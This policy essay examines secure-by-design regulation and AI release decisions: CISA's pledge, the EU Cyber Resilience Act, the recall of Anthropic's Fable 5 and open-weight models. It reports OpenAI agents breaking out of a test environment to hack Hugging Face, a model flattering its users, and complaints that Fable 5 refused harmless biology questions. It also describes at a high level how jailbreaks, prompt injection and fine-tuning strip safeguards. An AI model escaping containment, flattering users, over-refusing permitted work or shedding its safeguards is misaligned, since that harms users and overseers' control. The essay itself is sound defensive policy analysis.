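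The internet may carry a risk of this kind. The Council of Economic Advisers warned that its estimate was probably a small fraction of what a large-scale conflict in cyberspace could cost the United States. A total can be far too low because a real disaster hasn't happened yet, just as Florêncio and Herley showed that it can be far too high because of one false report of a huge loss. Low average losses are therefore a reasonable argument against delaying an AI model over the risk of more scams, but a very weak one against delaying it over the risk of a catastrophe.

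## Whether companies build security in without being made to

On the internet, companies often left out even cheap safeguards. If companies add protections on their own once they know about a danger, governments can let them release early and trust them to fix the flaws. Otherwise, when companies release first, the flaws harm other people until somebody makes the companies act.

### Why companies release software early

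Ross Anderson, a Cambridge computer scientist, argued in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) that bad incentives cause at least as much insecurity as bad engineering.

One company tends to dominate a software market. A program becomes more useful as more people use it, partly because other companies then write products that work with it. The first copy is expensive to make but further copies cost almost nothing, and customers dislike switching once they have learned a program. A company that spends an extra year on security may therefore find that a rival already has its customers. Anderson described the usual approach as "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3", and considered it perfectly rational in many such markets. Strict security controls can also put off the outside developers a new product needs, because they make programs harder to write.

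Buyers usually can't tell which product is more secure, so they can't reward the company that makes it. Anderson borrowed an example from the economist George Akerlof, in which 100 good used cars are worth $3,000 each, 100 bad ones are worth $1,000 each, and only the sellers know which is which. Buyers would offer the average, $2,000. At that price nobody sells a good car, so buyers learn to expect bad ones and the price falls to $1,000. In the same way, a software company can't charge more for security that its customers can't see.

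The losses also often fall on somebody else. A computer's owner might spend $100 to protect it, but would hardly spend $1 to stop criminals from using it to attack Amazon. Anderson's best evidence came from cash machines. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the burden of proof was on the customer, who could almost never meet it, so the banks grew careless and fraud became widespread. American banks had much less fraud and spent less on security. The comparison covers only a few countries, whose banks surely differed in other ways, but engineering alone can hardly explain the difference in fraud.

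Anderson's argument about dominant companies fits AI only partly because, as David Clark pointed out, people don't all need to use the same chatbot. His other two arguments fit better. A hospital can't easily tell how a model will behave under attack, and someone who receives a scam email written by a model isn't the developer's customer.

Companies sometimes improve security without being forced to. In 2002, Microsoft stopped work on Windows to look for security flaws. Google moved Android to a safer programming language, and OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. But worms had already embarrassed Microsoft, and Google's engineers found the safer language quicker to work with. These cases suggest that companies add protections when they expect to benefit, but they are much weaker evidence that companies will spend money to protect strangers.

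### CISA's campaign

CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, tried to change these incentives by persuasion. In April 2023 it published its secure by design principles with the National Security Agency, the FBI and foreign partners. It wanted software makers to take responsibility for their customers' security, be open about flaws, and put senior executives in charge of the work. According to Bright Defense's *CISA Pledge Adds Vendor Review Signal* (2026), an October 2023 revision gave more detail on transparency, leadership and accountability.

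Sixty-eight companies signed a voluntary pledge on 8 May 2024. Under CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge*, each company promises a good-faith effort over the following year to:

- get more customers to use multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password
- reduce the use of default passwords that are the same on every copy of a product
- reduce whole classes of vulnerability
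- get more customers to install patches
- let the public test its products and report flaws without fear of a lawsuit
- publish complete and timely records of its vulnerabilities
- give customers the logs they need to detect a break-in

The most ambitious goal is to reduce whole classes of vulnerability. One such class is SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a box meant for something like a name. A carelessly written program adds that text to its own command, and the database runs the result. A parameterised query sends the program's command and the user's text separately, so the database never treats the text as a command. If a company always uses parameterised queries, its programmers stop creating these flaws, so it doesn't have to find each one.

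Anderson had shown why finding flaws one at a time is discouraging. He imagined a program with a million bugs, each taking an average of a billion hours of testing to find. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year finds about one. A defender who tests for 10 million hours a year finds about 10,000, or 1 percent of the total, and so has about a 1 percent chance of having found the attacker's bug. (Anderson wrote 10 percent, but his figures give 1 percent, which strengthens his point.) He suggested that one way out was a single change, such as a new compiler, that removed a large share of the bugs at once.

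### What the pledge achieved

CISA neither enforces the pledge nor checks whether companies keep it. Six months after the launch, The Record interviewed CISA's Jack Cable in *CISA’s Jack Cable on secure-by-design pledge progress*. By then 248 companies had signed and about 15 reports showed measurable progress, which Cable said exceeded his expectations. CISA would not remove companies that did nothing, because it wanted customers to see which ones had failed to report. It also hoped an independent organisation would assess the results.

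Bright Defense, which sells security assessments, counted 367 signatories in July 2026. CISA's *Secure by Design Progress Reports* lists only ten companies. Even if all ten were among the original 68 signatories, only about one in seven of those would be listed. The list is incomplete. It omits the security company Sophos, which reported in July 2025 that it had made progress on all seven goals but not fully met them. Still, CISA's plan depended on customers noticing which companies had published nothing, and an incomplete list makes that difficult.

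Some of the reported changes are substantial. Microsoft said in April 2025 that it had put the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers on its most urgent security work for 11 months, but that figure measures effort, not the number of flaws that remained. Snowflake, which stores data for other companies, promised to end password-only sign-ins by November 2025. It already had a strong reason to do so, because in 2024 criminals had used stolen passwords to take data from Snowflake customers who didn't use a second check. Nobody seems to have compared companies that signed with similar ones that didn't, and companies already planning improvements were probably more likely to sign.

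The campaign lost its leaders in April 2025, when Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek resigned during the Trump administration's staff cuts. About 300 companies had signed its pledge by then, according to Nextgov/FCW's *CISA officials who led Secure by Design initiative resign* (2025). TechCentral.ie's *CISA’s Secure by Design initiative in limbo after key leaders resign* (2025) reported that companies had been urging CISA to scale the campaign back. They would have had little reason to do so if the pledge was only good publicity, which suggests that some felt pressure from the campaign. In TechRadar's *CISA loses two more cyber pros in resignations*, CISA's executive director, Bridget Bean, said that the agency's approaches would "evolve" but that it remained committed to the principles.

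That June, President Trump cancelled a Biden administration plan to use the government's power as a customer to make its software suppliers send CISA evidence that they developed their products securely.

CISA was still recovering from the cuts when it published a new strategic plan in October 2026 (Geller, 2026, *CISA promises proactive defense in new strategic plan*). It also had no place on the White House's AI task force. Experts thought its absence could make it harder for the task force to work with the companies that run power grids and other critical infrastructure (Geller, 2026, *As the White House touts its AI task force*).

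Lord and Zabierek launched a nonprofit, the Software Safety Institute, on 9 November 2026. DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA’s former Secure by Design chiefs launch their own software safety organization*, credits them with helping to persuade hundreds of companies to sign the pledge. In *Introducing the Software Safety Institute*, Zabierek and Lord (2026) write that the industry's incentives still "reward speed to market over customer safety", and that AI tools are now finding the same kinds of flaws that were most common 20 years ago. They had a reason to stress how much remained undone, because they were asking for donations, but they also had a reason to praise their own campaign, and their description of the industry resembles Anderson's from 2001.

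### Extending secure by design to AI

CISA applied the idea to AI early in the campaign. In August 2023 its AI security lead, Christine Lai, and its senior technical adviser, Jonathan Spring, argued in *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception* that "AI is a type of software system" and that AI developers should follow the same practices as other software developers. They said, for example, that programs that open model files should be written in languages that prevent memory errors. They also said developers should give flaws in AI systems public CVE numbers and list a model and its data among a product's components, so that customers know what they are relying on.

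In November 2023 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and CISA published guidelines for secure AI development, which agencies from 18 countries endorsed. The guidelines follow an AI system through four stages:

| Stage | What developers should do |
|---|---|
| Design | Work out how someone might attack the system, and weigh security along with performance when choosing a model |
| Development | Check suppliers, protect the model and its data, and keep records of where they came from |
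| Deployment | Guard the model against theft and tampering, prepare for incidents, and release it only after a security evaluation |
| Operation | Watch the system's inputs and behaviour, deliver updates safely, and share lessons with others |

The deployment advice is a modest form of safeguards first because it puts the evaluation before release, but it lets developers decide how good the result must be. The guidelines are voluntary and treat tests of a model's safety or fairness as a separate matter.

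### A secure model can still behave badly

That separation matters because protecting a model from attackers is different from making it behave well. In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users, and no attacker had caused this. The company could have followed all the guidelines on theft and tampering and still released the same model.

Lai and Spring accept that AI raises problems that ordinary security practice doesn't solve, such as altered images that cause a car's software to misread the road. They argue that these problems matter mainly once the rest of the system is secure, because until then an attacker who wants to change a model's output can break into the computer it runs on. This is a good reason to fix the ordinary flaws first, but it assumes an attacker. A model can also do harm without an attacker if it is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims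 its developers and users did not intend.

Secure by design has worked best where engineers could rule out a whole class of flaw. They can do this for memory errors because they can state the rule exactly: a program must never read or write outside the memory set aside for it. A compiler, the tool that turns code into a working program, can then reject code that might break the rule. Nobody can yet define "don't deceive the user" or "don't help anyone make a weapon" that precisely, and no tool can check a model's response to every possible request.

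A parameterised query keeps a program's commands separate from a user's text, but a language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text. Because of this, hidden instructions can manipulate the model, and training it to ignore them makes such attacks succeed less often but doesn't rule them out.

Developers rely on testing, which can only sample what a model does. If a developer tries 3,000 requests chosen at random and sees no failures, it can be about 95 percent confident that the model fails less than once in 1,000 requests of that kind. A model that receives a billion such requests a day could still fail up to a million times daily. The estimate also doesn't cover attackers, because they don't choose their requests at random.

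Ordinary security still helps to contain a model that behaves badly. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. Better isolation might have stopped them, whatever the reason for their behaviour. Lai and Spring's advice is therefore sound for the software around a model and useful against some attacks on the model itself, but it doesn't cover how to build a model that won't try to break out.

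This also worsens the problem with buyers that Anderson described. A software company can at least show customers that it writes code in a safer language. An AI developer that has spent heavily on making its model behave well has no comparable proof, so it may struggle to charge more than a careless rival.

### The Cyber Resilience Act and the UK code

The European Union has made secure design compulsory for most software and connected devices sold there. Its Cyber Resilience Act became law in 2024 and applies in full from December 2027. Makers will have to ensure their products have no known exploitable vulnerabilities when sold, choose secure default settings, and provide security updates, normally for at least five years. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

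One part of the law already applies. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* guidance, makers have had to report severe incidents and any vulnerability that attackers are exploiting since 11 September 2026. *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, sets out the deadlines. A company must send a first warning within 24 hours of learning of such a vulnerability, a fuller report within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a patch becoming available. For a severe incident, the final report is due a month after the fuller report.

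The reports go through a single online platform to national response teams and ENISA, which can withhold details from wider circulation in exceptional cases. Brombach (2026), in *CRA Reporting*, noted on 3 September that the platform was not yet available, eight days before companies had to use it.

The reporting duty fits AI awkwardly. Brombach explains that it covers a vulnerability only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has abused it in a system without the owner's permission. Using a downloaded open-weight model to write scam emails doesn't fit that definition, because the user is abusing his own copy on his own computer. A model that misleads its user without any attacker doesn't fit it either. A chatbot that people reach only through a website may also fall outside the Act, which covers online services mainly when a product depends on them. A separate EU law, the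 AI Act, requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce wider risks, but specifying how a model should behave is just as difficult under that law.

Britain has chosen a voluntary approach to AI security. In January 2025 its government published a code of practice with 13 principles. They cover much the same stages as the 2023 guidelines and add the safe disposal of old models and data. ETSI, a European standards body, based a technical specification on the code that April. Even without a law, a standard can have some force, because large customers can write it into their contracts. The code mostly concerns the security of AI systems, so a developer could meet it and still release a model that gives harmful advice.

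### Auditors for six AI companies

The American government has asked the largest AI developers for more than security, but it has not compelled them. On 3 December 2026 the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to dates for carrying out the voluntary accord they signed in September. By 31 December each company is to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor "to monitor model safety", according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. The companies are also to announce how they will introduce controls on their models' alignment, including controls to stop models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways.

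Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will aim to have an independent committee of their boards review compliance by then. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies must hire the auditors a month before the standards are due, and the standards will be internal, so at first an auditor may have little to measure a company against except the company's own plans.

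Anderson described problems with companies paying for their own security evaluations. Under an early American scheme, the government tested the security of products it intended to use. Later schemes let the maker choose and pay the evaluator, which encouraged makers to look for whoever would ask the fewest questions or charge the least. Evaluators needed a licence, and the threat of losing it was supposed to keep them honest. But Anderson had worked on about half a dozen disputed cases and found the evaluation unsatisfactory in all of them. He thought one reason was that evaluators faced no real penalty for poor work.

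Disputed cases are the ones most likely to have gone wrong, so his experience doesn't show how often paid evaluations fail. Even an auditor who can't prove that a model is safe can do useful checks, such as whether the company ran the tests it promised and whether its monitoring was switched on. These checks would be more convincing if someone other than the company had the power to choose and dismiss the auditor. Schiff's MONITOR Act would come closer to this by putting independent testers under a government regulator.

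| Measure | Timing | Binding? | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISA pledge | From May 2024 | No | Nobody, though companies should publish their progress |
| UK AI security code | From January 2025 | No | Customers, if they ask for it |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting from September 2026, the rest from December 2027 | Yes | National authorities, though makers assess most products themselves |
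| White House dates for six AI companies | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | No | An auditor the company hires and a committee of its board |

### Do mandates protect large companies and bad habits?

Opponents argue that mandates favour large companies. Much of the work of complying, such as writing documents and hiring specialists, costs about the same however much a company sells. If this work cost €200,000, it would take 4 percent of revenue at a company with sales of €5 million, but 0.0004 percent at one with sales of €50 billion.

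The Cyber Resilience Act has produced little evidence so far. *CYBERFORT* (2026) describes a tool to help small companies comply with it. In a completed case study, the tool matched a security-monitoring product to 42 of the Act's objectives and found that 15 had no corresponding control. It also recorded 30 risks, 12 of them critical. Even a product made for security specialists evidently needed a lot of work, though some of the gaps may have been missing paperwork. One product also can't show whether small companies have a harder time complying than large ones. The Act exempts small companies from fines for missing the 24-hour deadline.

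The objection is weaker for the most advanced AI models, because only very rich companies can afford to train them. A rule that applied only to those models would add little to the expense that already keeps small companies out. The added expense would be a much more serious problem if the rule also covered people who adapt open-weight models for modest purposes.

Mandates can also entrench poor practice by rewarding companies for passing a test that misses the real problem. *Insecure by Design in the Backbone of Critical Infrastructure* (2023) examined equipment that controls industrial machinery and found serious weaknesses in its basic design. Yet 74 percent of the products had a security certificate. Some certificates covered only part of a product, and many evaluators checked only that the security features worked, not whether they were any good. Customers who trusted the certificate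 may have been worse off than if they had known the product might be insecure.

Laws on AI could easily repeat this mistake. A law written in 2023 might well have required developers to train their models to refuse dangerous requests, since that was the usual safeguard. Later experiments with filtering training data suggest that developers can sometimes do better. Lawmakers usually avoid this problem by specifying the result and letting developers choose the method, but that is difficult when nobody can define or measure the result precisely.

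Another approach is to make whoever can prevent a loss pay for it, as American law did with cash machines. The law didn't tell banks which security measures to buy, yet American banks spent less on security than European banks and suffered less fraud. Holding AI developers liable for some of the harm their models cause would similarly leave the choice of safeguards to the people who know most about them, and a small company wouldn't need a compliance department for risks its product doesn't create. But courts would have to decide how much of a scam to blame on the model, which is harder than deciding who pays for a disputed withdrawal. Liability would also be a much weaker deterrent against catastrophes, because a company can't pay more than it owns.

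## What can be recalled or repaired after release

Early release is easier to defend if the maker can recall or repair the product, and its ability to do so depends mostly on where the copies are. A software maker often has to rely on customers to install its patches. The developer of a hosted AI model can switch it off for everyone, while the developer of an open-weight model can't change or delete the copies people have downloaded.

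### From report to patch to installation

After the maker publishes a patch for a reported flaw, the owner of each affected machine still has to install it, though phones and browsers now mostly update themselves. Hospitals and factories are slower to update, partly because a restart interrupts their work and an update may break older equipment.

Microsoft published a patch for the flaw behind WannaCry on 14 March 2017. The worm began to spread 59 days later, on 12 May, and infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. NotPetya used the same flaw on 27 June, 15 weeks after the patch came out and six weeks after WannaCry became world news. It also infected patched machines, because once inside a company it could spread using stolen passwords.

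Many organisations affected by the Log4Shell flaw didn't know they had anything to patch. The flaw, which became public in December 2021, was in Log4j, a free component that Java programs use to record their activity. An attacker could take over a server by sending it text that Log4j would record. The volunteers who maintain Log4j published a first fix within about three weeks of learning of the flaw. But Log4j was often a component of another component, so an organisation could be running it without having chosen it. The security company Tenable found that the share of machines with the flaw fell from 10 percent in December 2021 to 2.5 percent in October 2022. An attacker often needs only one such machine, however, and Tenable found that 72 percent of organisations were still vulnerable in October.

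AI is making the delay between publishing a security fix and installing it more dangerous. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested this on Firefox using GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. With $1,000 of computing, the model used the fixes to find the flaws and built an attack that could read files and steal saved passwords from anyone who opened a malicious web page. The attack worked on six recent versions of the browser. Even people who install every update immediately would have been at risk, because Mozilla had not yet sent them the fixes. Mozilla can shorten that delay itself, which is much easier than persuading the owners of old hospital computers to restart them for an update.

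### Switching off Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on Tuesday 9 June 2026. That Friday, the US government directed the company to suspend all access by foreign nationals to Fable 5 and to Mythos 5, its less restricted version. The directive covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

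Willison (2026), in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, recorded when he lost access to the model. His script sent it a greeting about once a minute. Fable 5 answered at 9:58 pm Eastern time, and a minute later he got an error message recommending an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. He measured only his own access, but by his log, the withdrawal came about four hours and 38 minutes after the order. OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o the year before took about a day.

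The withdrawal was abrupt for customers. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls it the first known American use of export controls against a particular advanced AI model. The law firm warned that companies might be running Fable 5 inside sales tools or code-management systems without realising it, and that American staff could lose the service too. Fable 5 had been available for only three days, so few businesses can have depended on it heavily. Withdrawing a hosted model after a year of use would disrupt far more, so a government or developer might hesitate to do it even though the developer could still switch the model off.

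Switching off a model also doesn't undo what people have already done with it. A user who had found a vulnerability with Fable 5 on Wednesday still knew about it on Saturday. A shutdown wouldn't affect a stolen copy of the weights either.

The government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day with an improved classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks dangerous requests and answers. Anthropic says that in over 99 percent of cases the classifier blocks the technique that had worried the government, but that it also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports complaints that Fable 5 had become worse at coding tasks and refused basic questions about biology.

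The recall worked much better than the repair. Anthropic could remove the model for everyone in an evening, but after nearly three weeks it had blocked one known technique, and the fix had some drawbacks for ordinary users. The company expects people to find other techniques, because it thinks making any model completely resistant is probably impossible.

### Whether the recall was justified

The government was able to have the model withdrawn, but that doesn't show it was right to do so. It gave the order after Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

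Anthropic complied with the directive but objected to it in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company said the directive gave no specific details about the security concern, and that one narrow jailbreak (a way of bypassing a model's safeguards) did not justify recalling a product available to hundreds of millions of people. It argued that every developer's safeguards have such gaps, so the same standard "would essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic later tested other models on the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

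If those tests are right, the recall prevented very little, because anyone who lost access to Fable 5 could have done the same thing with another model. But the tests are Anthropic's own, and the company was defending its product. Anthropic says that researchers from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extremely strong.

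The government can reasonably reply that it had to decide before anyone had finished comparing Fable 5 with other models, and that withdrawing a hosted model is reversible. This is a good argument for suspending access for a few days while experts check a report, but a much weaker one for a suspension of nearly three weeks if less capable models could do the same.

Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It has begun drafting a common way to judge how serious a jailbreak is with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Under the draft, a jailbreak's seriousness depends on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily somebody could find it. Amazon's technique would presumably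 have scored low on the first criterion. The companies have an interest in a scale that rarely leads to a recall, so a government would need to set the threshold for a recall itself.

On 16 June, four days after the order, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2. CAISI (2026) found that it was about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models that Anthropic says could write the demonstration in Amazon's report. GLM-5.2's safeguards also did not stop it from helping to develop attacks. Anyone could download a model that could probably do what had worried the government, and no order to Z.ai could remove the copies from people's computers.

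Restricting access to closed models still gained defenders some time, so Uren (2026) went too far in arguing, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that open-weight models had made the debate over such restrictions irrelevant. The open-weight GLM-5.2 matched a model from February, but the abilities that Anthropic was withholding from the public were considerably stronger.

### Why copies of open weights persist

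*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) says that open-weight models have "no undo button". Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model offline, copy it and share it. The developer can stop offering the files, but it doesn't know where all the copies are and can't change them.

Releasing a new version of an AI model doesn't remove the old one. An old web browser gradually becomes useless as websites change, which gives even reluctant users some reason to update, but a downloaded model keeps all its abilities. A safer and more capable successor may attract most honest users, but a criminal can keep the old version or remove the safeguards from the new one.

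A model's safeguards can be removed because its refusal of dangerous requests depends on the same weights as everything else it does. Someone who has the weights can train the model further until it stops refusing, for a tiny fraction of what the original training cost. Özcan and colleagues add that someone who trains a model further for a harmless purpose may weaken its safeguards without noticing, because standard tests often miss the change.

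Many of a hosted model's safeguards are separate systems, like the classifier that Anthropic added to Fable 5, and a person running a downloaded model can leave them out. Baptista and Chen reported that Z.ai had protected GLM-5.3 by screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work and training it to reject malicious tasks. Only the training necessarily comes with the public weights. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work for Z.ai's competitor Anthropic, found that simple techniques defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated attacks. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

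Licences are a weak substitute for technical control. Meta prohibited military use of its open-weight models, but Chinese researchers allegedly used them for military purposes.

### Counting the altered copies

For *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, 10a Labs (2026) searched Hugging Face for models whose safeguards somebody had deliberately removed. The search covered January 2024 to March 2026 and found 3,471 altered models and 8,164 repackaged copies of them, an average of 2.4 copies each. Most of the copies were smaller and easier to run on an ordinary computer. The people who repackaged the models were mostly not the people who had altered them, so a copy could remain available after the maker deleted the original.

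*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) had earlier counted 11,598 altered models, close to the 12,360 items that 10a Labs found when it included copies, combinations of models and harmful training data. The 11,598 models were downloaded an average of 15,461 times each, but downloads are a poor guide to the number of users, since one person or an automated program can download the same model many times. Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 models altered by one popular method in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024, according to the public radio station WYSU (2026).

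Most people who want altered models may have no plan to hurt anyone. 10a Labs used an AI model to classify 1,643 programs built on them, and the model labelled 25 percent as explicitly malicious. The rest, including chatbots, document-processing tools and security software, could serve harmless or harmful purposes.

Websites could still make altered models harder to find. Three accounts produced 52 percent of the repackaged copies, and one of them has since disappeared from Hugging Face along with its models. Removing a few busy accounts might deter casual users, but people who already have the files can keep them or post them elsewhere.

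### How far open models trail closed ones

The gap between open and closed models determines how long a dangerous ability can still be withdrawn. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured this gap by looking for the first public closed model to reach each major open model's score on a common scale. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

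Open models lag further behind closed models in hacking than in general ability, where Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the usual gap at about four months. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, found that GLM-5.2, from June 2026, performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier, depending on the hacking test. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry at the research group Epoch AI, makes a similar comparison for GLM-5.3.

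| Source | Open model | What it measures | Months behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General ability | About 3 |
| Raschka | Amazon Ergo | General ability | About 6 |
| Mozilla | Average of open models | General ability | About 4 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |

These measures count only closed models that the public could use, so the gap between open models and the companies' best internal models is larger. Still, Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, less than five months after the government had Fable 5 withdrawn, and anyone could then download a model with a higher general score than Fable 5.

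A high general score doesn't guarantee equal skill at hacking. In July, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compared Kimi K3 with the best American models. One test asked each model to exploit 41 flaws in the part of Google's Chrome that runs websites' code. Kimi K3 never managed to run programs of its choice through any of the flaws, while the best models did so through an average of 20. In a simulated attack on a company's network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, and the best models completed 28.5.

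The testers had turned off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks. In one of ten attempts, it finished the whole simulated attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Nobody defended the simulated network, so this doesn't show that Kimi K3 could break into a well-protected company.

### Protections that come with the weights

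A developer can't add protections to copies that other people already have, so it has to build them into the model before release. One way is to filter dangerous information out of the training data, as in *Deep Ignorance*. An attacker then has to teach the model that information almost from the beginning, instead of only training it to stop refusing. But the filtered models could still use the information when someone supplied it along with a question, for example through a search tool. Filtering therefore helps most against people who can't find the information themselves.

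The November 2025 update to *International AI Safety Report 2025* noted the evidence that filtering resists misuse better than other methods, but still described protections for open-weight models as immature.

Another approach is tamper-resistant training, in which the developer repeatedly simulates an attacker who trains the model further to restore a dangerous ability. The developer then adjusts the model so that the simulated attack makes less progress, while trying to preserve its other abilities. But a real attacker can use different examples or train for longer than the simulated one. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* the criticism that such methods either weaken useful abilities or fail against determined attackers, though they think it is too early to give up on them.

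Moonshot tried a more limited version of filtering with Kimi K3.1 Pro. In *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, Constantin (2026) reports that the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training so that the release would not extend what freely available models can do. In *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*, Baptista (2026) connects the decision to growing concern about AI-assisted hacking.

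On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained without the cuts solved 90.5 percent of the tasks. The released version solved 81 percent, and Kimi K3, the model it replaced, solved 33.3 percent. The cuts doubled the failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 percent, but removed only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3.

One likely reason is that skill at hacking overlaps heavily with skill at programming, which Moonshot was trying to improve. The filter also came late. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the new model is Kimi K3 with much more training, so the filter could affect only what Moonshot added, not what Kimi K3 had already learned. The experiment in *Deep Ignorance* began earlier in training and dealt with biological knowledge that most people never need.

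*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* explains that Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find security flaws, and that the model also became very good at exploiting them. Z.ai delayed publishing the weights because of the risk. A delay gives defenders time to prepare, but it doesn't make the model less dangerous once the weights are published.

### OpenAI's worst-case test and marginal risk

OpenAI assumed that people would remove the safeguards from gpt-oss, the open-weight model it released in August 2025. The company had postponed the release for more safety testing, during which it trained the model to perform malicious tasks and measured how dangerous it became. According to Özcan and colleagues, OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss was not "substantially" more dangerous than other models already available, and published it. People then produced hundreds of versions with the safeguards removed.

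OpenAI was right to test an altered version of the model, because attackers can remove an open-weight model's refusals. It had therefore already taken altered copies into account before they appeared, so their existence doesn't show that the decision to release the model was wrong.

However, the conclusion depends on marginal risk, which can mislead in two ways. First, it depends on which models are compared. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with closed models as well as open ones. If a closed model has the same dangerous ability but its developer blocks most harmful requests and bans people who keep trying, a criminal can't use that ability nearly as freely. An open model that only matches the closed model's ability may therefore add a good deal of risk. Anthropic's defence of Fable 5 is stronger in this respect because it showed what other models would actually do for a user.

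The other problem is that each new model is compared with those already released, so the baseline keeps rising. If each open model is 5 percent more capable of helping an attacker than the last, that ability more than doubles after 15 releases. If nobody considers 5 percent substantial, every developer could still honestly say that its own model added little. DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks of gpt-oss without publishing comparable tests, as Özcan and colleagues point out, and each of those releases made the next one easier to justify.

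But a developer that ignores marginal risk may give up something useful for very little safety. By Moonshot's count, DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash solved 85.7 percent of the hacking tasks, more than Kimi K3.1 Pro solved after the cuts. An attacker could download DeepSeek's model instead. Moonshot's cuts would have achieved more if its rivals had made similar ones.

### The benefits of a model nobody can withdraw

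Supporters of open weights value the permanence that worries their critics. One of their best examples is the Fable 5 withdrawal, in which a single order took the model away from everybody, including users the government had no objection to. A company with its own copy of an open model can keep using it whatever happens to the developer. Mozilla also describes farmers in East Africa who diagnose diseased cassava leaves with a small model on their phones, without any signal.

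Users can also repair open models themselves. If a hosted model refuses harmless biology questions, its users have to complain and wait, but a laboratory with an open model can retrain it. Users of open models can keep a version that suits them when the developer releases a worse one, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Outside researchers can examine the same version of an open model for years without the developer's permission.

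Z.ai made a similar argument for GLM-5.3. Baptista and Chen report that the company wanted to give small security teams and open-source developers the kind of tool that Anthropic had reserved for selected organisations. Fasano and colleagues accept that defenders can benefit too. An open model might be the only capable one available to an open-source maintainer outside Anthropic's programme. Whether this helps defenders more than attackers depends largely on how quickly people install the resulting patches, and many were slow to install the patches available for WannaCry and Log4Shell.

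### Amodei's answer

In July 2026, Anthropic published Dario Amodei's reply to the open-weights letter. He began by denying that the company had ever wanted to ban open-weights models, and he called those without dangerous abilities a public good. He argued that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese open models would do nothing about misuse, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones misusing them.

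He disagreed with the letter's claims that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily favours defenders. He gave the example of a capable model that might help somebody quickly turn widely available materials into a dangerous virus. Producing and distributing a defence would take years even if everything went well, and nobody could withdraw the model's weights in the meantime.

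To address this danger, Amodei mainly proposed mandatory testing before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. The tests would cover hacking, biological weapons and alignment. Less capable models, such as those from universities and start-ups, would be exempt. He wanted to use the tests to determine whether an open model was too risky, instead of having governments decide in advance. He also thought new training methods might make open models safer. Separately, he asked for tighter controls on selling chips to China and action against companies that train their models on the output of American models. Both measures would also hold back Anthropic's competitors.

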